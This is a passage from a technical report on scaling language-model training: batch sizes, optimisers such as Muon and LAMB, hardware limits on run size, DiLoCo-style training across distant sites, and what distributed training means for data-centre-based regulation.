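| 65,536 | 128 million | 28.4 trillion | 222,000 | 12 | 19.2 million |

Doubling the machine once shortens the run to 30 days, against an ideal of 27, and uses only 12% more GPU-hours. The third doubling saves only six days and adds 4.9 million GPU-hours. MFU would be equally high in all four rows, because it counts the extra tokens as useful work.

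### The case for small batches

Many researchers believed that very small batches made language-model training unstable. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to Adam's β₂, a setting that most people leave unchanged. β₂ is the fraction of its old value that Adam's running average of squared gradients keeps at each step. With β₂ at 0.95, a gradient loses half its influence after about 13.5 steps, which is about 6,900 texts at a batch size of 512 but fewer than 14 at a batch size of one. To average over the same amount of text, a batch size of one needs a β₂ of 0.9999.

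With this correction, training was stable even with one text per step. Marek and colleagues tuned four optimisers for a 30-million-parameter model at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 texts, and all four did best at the smallest batch. Even plain stochastic gradient descent, which stores no optimiser state, was competitive at that size. As the batch grew, results got worse and the gap between optimisers widened. They attribute this to large batches taking fewer, longer steps, which need a better prediction of how the loss will change.

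These results fit the idea of a critical batch size, since the classic formula also predicts that small batches waste no tokens. Tiny batches would still be impractical for a large run, because most of its chips would be idle. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that gives maximum throughput. They advise against accumulating gradients over several micro-batches unless the run, like the example, has several copies of the model on several devices. The largest model they pretrained in their tests had 1.3 billion parameters.

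A benchmark result from June 2026 shows how much a smaller batch can save on a small machine. HPE, a server maker, trained Llama 3.1 405B to the MLPerf target on a single GB300 rack. Its statement in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* gives three times:

| Change | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 475 |
| Warm-up cut to 150 steps | 158 |
| Smaller batch as well | 50 |

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. HPE made these changes in the Open division, where entrants may alter the training recipe. The hardware was the same each time, so the tenfold gain mostly reflects how badly the starting settings suited one rack. HPE doesn't publish the batch sizes in the statement, but if the last improvement came entirely from needing fewer tokens, the trade-off formula implies that the original batch was at least 2.2 times the critical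 size for this target.

The same document contains a result from the cloud company CoreWeave, which trained the model to the target in 9.77 minutes on 4,096 GB300s. This run used about 670 GPU-hours, compared with about 60 for HPE's best run. It was five times as fast as HPE's run but used 57 times as many GPUs. The two runs used different recipes, so batch size may not explain the whole difference.

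CoreWeave also ran DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 GPUs, in 5.54, 3.09 and 2.02 minutes. Four times as many GPUs gave only 2.7 times the speed, though CoreWeave describes this as near-linear scaling. Time to a fixed quality is a stricter test than tokens per second, because it includes the time spent on any tokens wasted by using too large a batch.

### LARS and LAMB

Optimisers designed for large batches were a popular research topic in the late 2010s. Large batches call for a high learning rate, and in some networks a rate that suited one layer made another diverge. LARS (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling), which You, Gitman and Ginsburg introduced in 2017, gives each layer its own step size. Leaving out momentum and weight decay, the update for layer l is

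change in w_l = −η × (‖w_l‖ ÷ ‖g_l‖) × g_l

where w_l is the layer's weights, g_l its gradient, η the learning rate and ‖ ‖ the length of a list of numbers. Dividing by the gradient's length leaves only its direction. If η is 0.001 and the weights have a length of 50, the layer moves by 0.05 whether its gradient is large or small.

Yang You and colleagues used LARS to train ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset in 20 minutes, with 2,048 Intel processors and batches of 32,000 images. LAMB, from 2019, applies LARS's scaling to Adam's update instead of the raw gradient. It cut the training time of BERT, an early language model, from three days to 76 minutes on a pod of 1,024 TPUs.

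Later work suggests that large batches don't require the special update rules of LARS and LAMB. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021), Nado and colleagues matched their results at the same batch sizes by carefully tuning ordinary momentum and Adam. For BERT, a law from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch of about 12 million tokens. LAMB's developers used a main batch of 4 million, well below that, and saw no further speed-up when they doubled a larger batch to 16.8 million. The limit seems to have come from redundancy in the gradients, which a different optimiser can't easily remove. Modern runs can also keep large batches stable in other ways, such as limiting the size of the gradient.

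### Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Adam treats a weight matrix as a long list of separate numbers. Several newer optimisers use the structure of the matrix. Shampoo, from 2018, keeps a running sum L of GGᵀ and a running sum R of GᵀG, where G is the gradient matrix. These sums record which combinations of rows and columns tend to change together. Shampoo uses them to shrink the update in directions where gradients are usually large. SOAP, from 2024, uses L and R to find better coordinates for the matrix, then runs Adam in them.

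Muon is simpler and has become the main rival to Adam. Any matrix can be written as a set of input directions, a matching set of output directions and a stretching factor for each pair. Muon takes the running average of the gradients, called the momentum M, and sets every factor to 1. This is called orthogonalisation, and for a matrix with at least as many rows as columns the formula is

update = M(MᵀM)^(−1/2)

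A few strong directions usually dominate the momentum matrix M. Orthogonalising M gives the weak directions equal weight. Doing this exactly requires an inverse square root, which would be slow to compute on a GPU, so Muon approximates it with about five rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iterations.

The table compares the four for a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is the shorter side.

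| | Adam | Shampoo | SOAP | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Average gradient ÷ root of average square, for each weight | L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4) | Adam in the coordinates from L and R | Orthogonalised momentum |
| Numbers stored per weight, square matrix | 2 | 2 or more | 6 | 1 |
| Extra arithmetic per step | About 12 FLOP per weight | Two matrix products, plus matrix roots from time to time | Several matrix products, plus new coordinates from time to time | About 20m + 10m²/n FLOP per weight |
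| Needs the whole matrix | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the example, Muon would save 4 bytes per parameter, or about 1.6 TB for each full set of optimiser state. It needs roughly 390,000 FLOP per weight, over 30,000 times as much as Adam. But the forward and backward passes need 96 million FLOP per weight, so Muon adds only 0.4% if the machine does its work once.

### Orthogonalising a matrix split over many GPUs

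Unlike Muon, Adam can update any piece of a matrix without using the rest, so it works well with sharding. *DMuon-2* (2026) proves that orthogonalising blocks of rows separately gives the same result as orthogonalising the whole matrix only if every row is at right angles to every row in the other blocks.

For example, suppose a matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each on a different GPU. Orthogonalising each row separately changes nothing, because both already have length 1. Orthogonalising the whole matrix gives (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). The original rows point partly in the same direction, and a GPU needs both rows to correct for this.

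The simplest solution is to gather every matrix on every GPU that needs it. *DMuon* (2026) identifies two drawbacks, extra communication and repeated arithmetic. In the example, the optimiser state is spread over 128 copies, so collecting the momentum in BF16 would add 0.13 seconds per step at 100 GB/s. If all 128 copies orthogonalised every matrix, the arithmetic would take about 2.5 seconds at 40% of peak, making each step 50% longer.

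Most recent systems therefore assign each matrix to an owner. The other GPUs send their pieces to the owner, which orthogonalises the matrix and returns the update. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes how to share the work evenly. The software sorts the matrices by how much work they need, then assigns each in turn to the least busy group of GPUs, starting with the most demanding. The network carries the next set of matrices while the matrix units process the current one. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), assigning owners made training on 1,024 Chinese accelerators 1.10 times as fast, with a step time of 28.9 seconds.

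The example's layers also contain only 882 large matrices for 8,192 GPUs. If each matrix were assigned to one GPU, most GPUs would have nothing to orthogonalise. Orthogonalising each of the largest matrices would take about 0.33 seconds, which would add about 7% to the step time unless it overlapped with other work.

On a machine with a slow scale-out network, repeating some arithmetic can be better than sending data. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) divides the optimiser's work within small groups of well-connected chips and repeats it in every group, so that no optimiser traffic uses the slow links. In a mixture-of-experts model, Muon needs no extra communication for an expert's matrices if they sit whole on one GPU.

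Other methods change the algorithm and accept a somewhat different update:

- Dion works with a low-rank approximation of the momentum, which is much smaller than the full matrix. Its successor, described in *Dion2* (2025), orthogonalises only some of the rows or columns at each step.
- Block-wise Muon orthogonalises each GPU's piece separately. *Muon-LoGo* (2026) starts from this method but first exchanges a few statistics about the pieces, then gathers only the matrices whose pieces differ most.
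- *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses the full method only on some steps and rescales rows on the others. Full orthogonalisation on every third step cuts the optimiser's traffic to about a third.

According to *Muon-LoGo*, Moonshot AI treats each attention head's part of a matrix as a separate matrix in Kimi K3. In the example, this would cut the arithmetic for the largest attention matrices by a factor of about 190, because each block would be only 128 numbers wide. Optimisers that exchange updates only once in many steps, such as MuLoCo, are mainly useful when the links between sites are slow.

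### How much faster Muon is

In the most favourable widely cited result, which the AliceAI report repeats, Muon needs about half the training FLOP of AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, to perform comparably. Other tests find a much smaller gain. When Wen and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Muon and similar methods were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

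Tuning can easily distort such comparisons. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports results from the AlgoPerf optimiser benchmark for one distributed version of Muon with two sets of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. This version scored 0.31 with one set and 0.42 with the other. A badly tuned AdamW baseline could produce a similar gap in Muon's favour.

Production runs show that Muon works at scale. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and several other developers have since used it too. *Dion2* points out that Kimi's design helped, because its experts have small matrices that take little compute to orthogonalise. But nobody has published a repeat of a training run this large using well-tuned AdamW, so we can't tell from these models how much time Muon saved.

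A speed-up of 1.1 would still shorten the example run from 54 days to 49 and save nearly a million GPU-hours. An implementation that repeats the optimiser's arithmetic on every copy of the model would instead lengthen the run to 75 days. A team should therefore measure the full step time on its own machine, as well as the loss per token, before switching optimisers.

### The largest run a machine can carry

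The critical batch size also helps determine how large training runs can become. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled dense training runs that last three months. They estimated that utilisation falls noticeably above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP on H100s, and that runs much above 10³¹ FLOP are impossible. The example needs 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1/500 of the first threshold.

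The argument starts from the rule of thumb that a model with N parameters should train on 20N tokens. Doubling the parameters then doubles the tokens and quadruples the work, so a run with a fixed deadline needs four times as many GPUs. The batch grows much more slowly than the number of tokens in the baseline, so the run has more steps and each has to finish sooner. Engineers have to cut the matrices into smaller pieces, until the links and HBM can no longer supply data as fast as the GPUs can process it. The limit of 2 × 10²⁸ is the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

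More GPUs can make up for low utilisation, but they can't shorten the fixed delay in each operation. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of this calculation:

1. With a batch of B tokens, the run has 20N/B steps. If it lasts T seconds, each step can take at most TB/(20N).
2. A model with n layers needs at least 4n matrix multiplications in sequence per step, two per layer in each direction. Each takes at least t seconds, however small it is.
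3. So 4nt can be at most TB/(20N), which means N can be at most TB/(80nt).

In a three-month training run with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, a model can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take around 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Even with unlimited bandwidth, utilisation would be good only up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Both limits grow with the square of the batch size, and the baseline uses conservative batch sizes. It assumes 24 million tokens for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, while the law from Bergsma and colleagues would allow about 75 million in exchange for training on 20% more data. Epoch AI calculates that with the faster batch-size growth measured by Zhang and colleagues, utilisation would fall at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Using the example's batch of 16 million tokens and its 126 layers would raise the absolute latency limit to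 about 2 × 10³² FLOP. A six-month run would multiply that limit by four.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's bandwidth formula treats a group of closely linked GPUs as one large chip. The table shows its results for newer racks in BF16, using the original batch size of 4 million tokens and 100 layers.

| Group | Scale-out network, per GPU | Bandwidth limit, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 50 GB/s | 2 × 10²⁸ |
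| GB200 NVL72 | 50 GB/s | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| GB200 NVL72 | 100 GB/s | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 200 GB/s | 5 × 10³¹ |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because the formula depends on the fourth power of the network bandwidth. Even so, bandwidth is unlikely to prevent BF16 runs of 10²⁸ FLOP on rack-scale machines. On Rubin, latency would become the tighter limit. Lower-precision arithmetic could undo much of the progress. If a GB200 rack with the faster network did its arithmetic at the 4-bit peak but still sent and stored 16-bit numbers, its bandwidth limit would fall by a factor of 256, to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

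Latency has improved more slowly than any other important hardware measure since 2017, according to Epoch AI, so the second limit may last longer. It is still far from affecting real runs. In the example, the unavoidable delays take up about 5 milliseconds of a 4.75-second step. Cost will probably stop growth first. A three-month run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 2.5 million GB200s at 40% MFU, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental rates.

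## Training over slow links between sites

Suppose the planners of the example run can get power for only 4,096 GPUs in one place and have to put the other 4,096 in another city. After every step, each site has to send 810 GB of gradients to the other. On a 5 Gbit/s link the transfer takes about 22 minutes, while the step itself takes 4.75 seconds, so the run would last 40 years instead of 54 days.

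Operators of the largest machines increasingly face the problem of slow links between sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks, which join data centres in different regions.

The sites would need a link of about 1.4 Tbit/s to complete the exchange within one step, or they would have to send about 270 times less data. Researchers cope with slow links in three ways: sending fewer bits, exchanging data less often, and computing during the transfer. Most systems combine these methods.

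### Sending fewer bits

Quantisation rounds each number to a shorter format. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the example's exchange from 22 minutes to 5.4.

Sparsification means sending only some of the gradients. In the top-k version, each site sends the largest ones, say a quarter of them, and treats the rest as zero. It also sends a map, with one bit per parameter, showing which gradients it sent. At 4 bits per gradient, the total including the map is 2 bits per parameter, and the exchange takes 2.7 minutes. If the sites send a random selection instead, they can set it in advance and skip the map, but they leave out many large gradients.

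Low-rank compression replaces a matrix with the product of two thin ones. In the example, the gradient of each of the largest weight matrices is 16,384 by 53,248, or 872 million numbers. If 64 directions capture most of this gradient, the sites can instead send a 16,384 by 64 matrix and a 64 by 53,248 matrix, which together contain 196 times fewer numbers.

All of these methods lose information. With error feedback, each site stores whatever it failed to send and adds it to the next gradient. Suppose a gradient is 0.4 at every step and the format can represent only whole numbers. Without error feedback, the site sends 0 every time, but with it, the site sends 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 over the first five steps, which adds up to 2, or five times 0.4.

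Small rounding errors can build up and raise the loss if nothing corrects them. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated four sites that trained a network of 22,000 parameters and exchanged 4-bit updates through a central hub. The hub sent the sites a rounded update but applied the unrounded one to its own copy of the model, so the sites' copies slowly drifted away from the hub's. After 40 exchanges the loss was 1.8% higher than with a perfect link, and after 640 it was 86% higher. The penalty disappeared when the hub also applied the rounded update to its own copy.

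Four bits per number seems to be about the practical minimum for simple rounding. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) reports that, on a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09%, 2-bit updates by 32% and 1-bit updates by 83%. Reddy used a single bit successfully on a 70-million-parameter language model, but those runs stopped very early in training, and the same 1-bit code failed on the small network when it was trained to convergence.

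In DeMo (decoupled momentum), from the company Nous Research, each machine accumulates momentum locally and sends only the components that are changing quickly. The original method assumed that the model fits on one accelerator. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by dividing the model across the accelerators within each machine. This version reached a similar loss to AdamW with full gradient exchange and trained substantially faster.

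In the example, compression alone is not enough. Even with a hundred times less data, each exchange would take 13 seconds, almost three times as long as a training step.

### Exchanging less often

In local SGD, each site trains on its own for H steps, and then the sites average their weights. The idea is decades old and became popular in federated learning, which trains a model on data spread over many phones or other devices without collecting it in one place. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) points out that if each site takes one step of plain gradient descent between exchanges, with batches of equal size, the method is the same as ordinary data parallelism. With more steps, the sites' weights move apart, and averaging them may produce a worse model than training together would have.

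DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, adapts local SGD to language models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, give the algorithm for M sites:

1. All sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site takes H steps of AdamW on its own share of the data. These are the inner steps, and site m ends them with weights θ_m.
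3. Each site calculates how far it has moved, Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The sites average these differences to get Δ.
5. An outer optimiser updates θ as if Δ were a gradient.
6. All sites continue from the new θ. Each keeps its own Adam averages.

The outer optimiser is gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past differences:

v ← 0.9v + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + 0.9v)

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average difference Δ is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. With an outer learning rate η of 0.4, the first outer step moves the weight by only 0.06. If Δ is 0.08 again in the next round, the second step is 0.09 because the momentum has grown. Momentum therefore speeds up movement that continues in the same direction from round to round and partly cancels movement that changes direction.

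A site can be as large as its operator likes. In the example, each of the two sites would hold 64 copies of the model and train them together in the ordinary way, so M is 2, not 128. If the sites exchanged weights every 500 steps, they would calculate for 40 minutes and then wait 22 minutes. 4-bit updates would cut the wait to 5.4 minutes, so the sites would spend 88% of their time calculating.

Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth needed for a model the same size as the one in the example. The table shows how much bandwidth is needed to keep the chips calculating 50% or 95% of the time.

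| Method | 50% of the time | 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 127 Gbit/s | 324 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 19 Gbit/s | 184 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 2 Gbit/s | 34 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.7 Gbit/s | 13 Gbit/s |

The simulation assumes 26-second steps. The example's steps are 5.5 times shorter, so it would need about 5.5 times as much bandwidth in every row. DiLoCo saves much less in the right-hand column because each exchange still sends the whole model at once, and the chips can spend only about 1.4 seconds per step waiting, on average.

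### Calculating while the data travels

Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the weights into fragments and sends them one at a time, so that only a small part of the model crosses the link at once. This lowers peak traffic but not the total amount of data sent. The sites keep training while a fragment travels and merge the result a few steps later, which hardly affects the quality of the model if the delay is short.

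With 25 fragments and H at 100, the sites in the example would exchange a fragment every four steps, or every 19 seconds. At 4 bits per number, sending a fragment over the 5 Gbit/s link takes 13 seconds. The exchange, which previously took 22 minutes per step, could then run while training continues.

The sites still synchronize with one another, so if one stops, the rest have to wait. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, removes this dependence. It brings back the parameter server of the DistBelief era as a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary CPUs and keeps the shared version of the model. Groups of chips, called learners, train separately and send the syncer changes in weights instead of individual gradients.

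The system in "Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training" uses 24 fragments and handles one at every step:

1. Each learner trains without waiting for anyone. After every step it tells the syncer how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update of each fragment.
2. The syncer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. The quorum can be as low as one.
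3. If there is time to spare, the syncer waits a little longer so that more learners can join. This is the grace window.
4. The syncer fetches the fragment from the learners that reported and merges their changes, giving some more weight than others.
5. It applies the outer Nesterov step and sends the new fragment to all learners, which overwrite their own version.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be wasted. The system allows two training steps for each exchange. If each step takes 5 seconds, and reaching the quorum and sending the data take 7 seconds together, 3 of the 10 seconds are left. The syncer can spend most of that time waiting without delaying training.

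This short wait matters a lot when learners run at different speeds. In a test with eight learners on two generations of TPU, a quorum of one without a grace window kept the chips fully busy, but the average score on vision benchmarks was 25.7%. Adding the grace window raised the average to 37.0%. A run that always waited for all eight learners averaged 37.6%, but kept the chips busy only 84% of the time.

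A learner's weight is the number of tokens it processed multiplied by its tokens per step. Suppose one learner takes 24 steps of a million tokens each, and another, which has lost half its chips, takes 24 steps of half a million. The second processed half as many tokens, and each of its steps used a noisier gradient, so it gets a quarter of the first learner's weight.

The learners' changes are almost at right angles to one another, so merging eight changes of equal length by simple averaging gives a result only about 35% as long as each one. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, and the outer learning rate then needs less adjustment when learners are added or removed. With 16 learners, separate averaging raised the average text score from 52.7% to 54.5% and the vision score from 28.2% to 33.6%.

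### What Google simulated and what it ran

The announcement by Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, puts simulated and real results side by side. The table separates them.

| Measure | Decoupled DiLoCo | Ordinary training | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | 0.84 Gbit/s | 198 Gbit/s | Simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites |
| Goodput | 88% | 27% | Simulation of 1.2 million chips |
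| Average benchmark score | 64.1% | 64.4% | Real training of Gemma 4 models |
| Speed between distant sites | More than 20 times as fast | – | Real run with 12 billion parameters |

The bandwidth figures assume one-second steps and chips that compute 95% of the time. The figure for Decoupled DiLoCo also assumes 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates, the method needs 3.3 Gbit/s, so exchanging updates less often and overlapping the traffic with computation cuts the bandwidth by a factor of about 60, and using shorter numbers cuts it by another factor of four.

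Goodput is the share of machine time spent on useful steps. The 27% figure is for a baseline that cannot continue on its remaining chips after a failure. Modern systems can continue, which is called elasticity, and adding this ability raises the baseline to 58%. With 150,000 chips the gap shrinks further, to 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo against 88% for the baseline. The announcement's comparison therefore makes Decoupled DiLoCo's lead look much larger than it would be over a well-built alternative.

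The best evidence for Decoupled DiLoCo is that its benchmark scores were close to those of ordinary training. In the paper's tests of a model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, the run with simulated failures averaged 69.8% on text and 58.6% on vision, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training. The gaps were larger on individual tests. After the same brief fine-tuning, the model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and no simulated failures scored 18.6% on MMLU-Pro, while the ordinary model scored 21.4%. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Decoupled DiLoCo model did better, with 35.4% compared with 23.8%.

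For the 12-billion-parameter run, Google placed eight learners in four regions of the United States and connected them at 2–5 Gbit/s. The run went about as fast as one with all the learners in the same data centre, which shows that communication can stay in the background over long distances. The factor of 20 is weaker evidence, because the ordinary run was limited to the same bandwidth, and the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". The benchmark scores come from other models, so this run is evidence only about speed.

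### The loss of quality as sites multiply

Charles and colleagues made the most careful measurements of how DiLoCo affects the model. They tuned ordinary training and DiLoCo separately for models up to 2.4 billion parameters, with DiLoCo's sites exchanging updates every 30 steps. They used trends fitted to those results to choose settings for two larger models. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary training. The last column converts the loss at eight sites into extra computation, using their power law for ordinary training.

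| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites | Computation to make up the loss at 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.9 times |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5 times |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 1.3 times |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25 times |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – | – |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) interprets the study as showing a 1.5-fold penalty in computation when DiLoCo goes from one site to eight. That fits the middle of the table, but the penalty clearly fell as models grew. Epoch AI also gets a sixfold penalty by extending the trend to 10,000 participants, far beyond anything measured.

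The penalty may not vanish for large models. With four sites, it stayed at about 0.3% from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, though the largest models used predicted settings and careful tuning might have reduced it. With two sites there was no penalty, partly because the outer momentum is useful by itself. DiLoCo with a single site, which saves no communication, beat ordinary training at every model size.

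The 2026 results from Google look better. With eight learners, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on vision benchmarks, compared with 56.2%. Sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight on a 2-billion-parameter model. But benchmark averages are noisy, and a 1% difference in loss could easily fail to show up in them, so these results don't contradict the earlier study.

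Longer gaps between exchanges can raise the loss much more. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested links of 100–200 Mbit/s, which is closer to a home connection. With eight copies of the model on the slower link, increasing the number of steps between exchanges (H) from 500 to 1,000 raised the chips' utilisation from 74% to 85%, but it also raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) from 22.7 to 28.2. The loss itself rose by about 7%. A planner should therefore choose the smallest H that the link can support.

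### Models trained over the internet

Several groups have used these methods to train models on machines with different owners, connected by much slower links than those between data centres. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size with ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates. The participants computed for about 38 minutes between 7-minute exchanges of updates, so they were computing 84% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and used a similar amount of computation. This suggests that the method didn't waste much computation, although a comparison with one small coding model is weak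 evidence.

SparseLoCo and MuLoCo combine DiLoCo with both quantisation and sparsification. MuLoCo also replaces AdamW with Muon in the inner steps, and Google's researchers mention it as a possible way to get below 4 bits. The largest model among these projects is Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI trained with SparseLoCo. It has 72 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion for Nous Research's Consilience.

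Most of these systems require every participant to hold a full copy of the model, a limitation that *FoMoE* (2026) tries to remove. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1.15 TB for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, which would fill the memory of seven GB200s. People with a single gaming PC can't take part. Pluralis Research avoids the problem with pipeline parallelism, in which each participant holds only a few layers and compresses the activations it passes on by up to 100 times. Participants have trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

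Epoch AI thinks bandwidth still leaves plenty of room for growth. If INTELLECT-1's developers had sent only a quarter of the numbers in each update, at 4 bits each, the same links could have supported a model eight times as large. Streaming would allow the model to double in size again. A model 16 times as large, with 16 times the training data, needs 256 times the computation, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is less than half of the example run, and the estimate leaves out the bits needed to mark which numbers the sites are sending.

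Finding enough chips is the harder problem. The largest active network that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 was Covenant AI's, which delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. That is a ninth of the example machine's useful speed, so the example run would take well over a year on that network.

### Buying bandwidth instead

A company that owns all its sites can also lay enough fibre to keep using ordinary training methods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a design for a 10 GW machine with 3.7 million GB200s at 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would stand next to a gas power plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would join the sites in a ring.

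The imagined run trains an MoE model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 30% MFU it takes about 100 days. The network requirements follow in four steps:

1. The law from Bergsma and colleagues puts the critical batch size at about 1.1 billion tokens for this much data.
2. The run therefore has 1.8 million steps, and each can take 4.8 seconds.
3. To lengthen the run by no more than 5%, the sites must exchange gradients in about 250 milliseconds. The gradients take 144 TB in BF16, and a link of 6 Pbit/s carries them in about 190 milliseconds.
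4. Light needs 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, which adds 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. The total is about 220 milliseconds.

Distance is a minor part of the problem. The links need 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic, but Epoch AI finds this bandwidth surprisingly cheap. Laying the cable would cost about $290 million, mostly for digging, and switches would add $120 million. The $410 million total is less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of building the data centres, excluding GPUs.

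This estimate is probably too low, because the breakdown covers only fibre and switches. Each channel carries 800 Gbit/s, so a 6 Pbit/s link needs 7,500 channels, with a transceiver at both ends of each. The ring would need about 345,000 transceivers. If we assume they cost $10,000 each, they would add about $3.5 billion. The network would still cost less than 5% as much as the buildings.

Companies have already taken smaller steps in this direction. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site in Ohio where fibre joins hundreds of thousands of GPUs in many buildings into a single machine. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there, with goodput above 85% in pretraining.

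Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Long links add points of failure, and a network that crosses several states needs permits in each of them. However, power supply favors several smaller sites, because requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and many places have some spare capacity but very few have 10 GW.

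### Which to choose

For a very large machine with one owner, buying bandwidth is better than using a training method that needs less of it but wastes computation. The buildings and GPU racks in the 10 GW design cost about $240 billion, and the network costs less than 2% of that, even with transceivers. Wasting 2% of the computation would therefore cost more than the network. At eight sites, DiLoCo wasted about 20% in the largest model that Charles and colleagues tested, and nobody has published a measurement for a model anywhere near the size that a 10 GW machine would train.

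The choice is less clear for the example run. Its two sites need about 27 Tbit/s, roughly half the capacity of one fibre pair, to exchange gradients in 5% of a step. If an operator has a spare pair to rent, ordinary training is again the simplest option. But digging a new 1,000 km route costs about $53 million, however little data it carries, compared with only about $380 million for the example's 128 racks at Epoch AI's prices. Streaming DiLoCo could run over a link thousands of times slower. The published results suggest the model would lose little or no quality with only two sites, though a team should first confirm this on a smaller model with its own data.

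Changing the algorithm makes most sense when the planner cannot freely arrange the chips, because spare capacity is available only at night, the chips are of different generations, or the machines belong to several owners. Google's researchers tested the use of spare capacity with a 2-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of learners for part of the run while keeping the total computation the same. Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 75% of the original time, while ordinary training was no faster because adding the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took too long.

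### Rules that depend on finding large data centres

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that authorities can spot the machines that train the most powerful models. The 10 GW design wouldn't change this much, since each of its sites would use as much power as a city, but regulators would have to count linked sites as one machine. Smaller runs would be harder to find. If the example's machine were split over 16 sites, each would have eight racks and draw roughly 1.6 MW, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Runs over the internet would be harder still to find, and Epoch AI concludes that they limit which models such rules can cover. In late 2025 the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models. Their computation had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough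 chips to catch up this decade. For now, rules based on large data centres can therefore work for frontier models, but not for models a few years behind them.

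## Running reinforcement learning on the same hardware

The example run produces a model that is good at continuing text. Developers then train it further to solve problems and use tools, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning (RL). RL runs on the same chips as pretraining but uses them differently, because the model generates its own training data.

### One reinforcement learning step

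A pretraining step starts with text that already exists, while an RL step starts with a set of problems:

1. The model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each problem.
2. A checker scores them, for example by comparing the result with a known solution or running code against tests.
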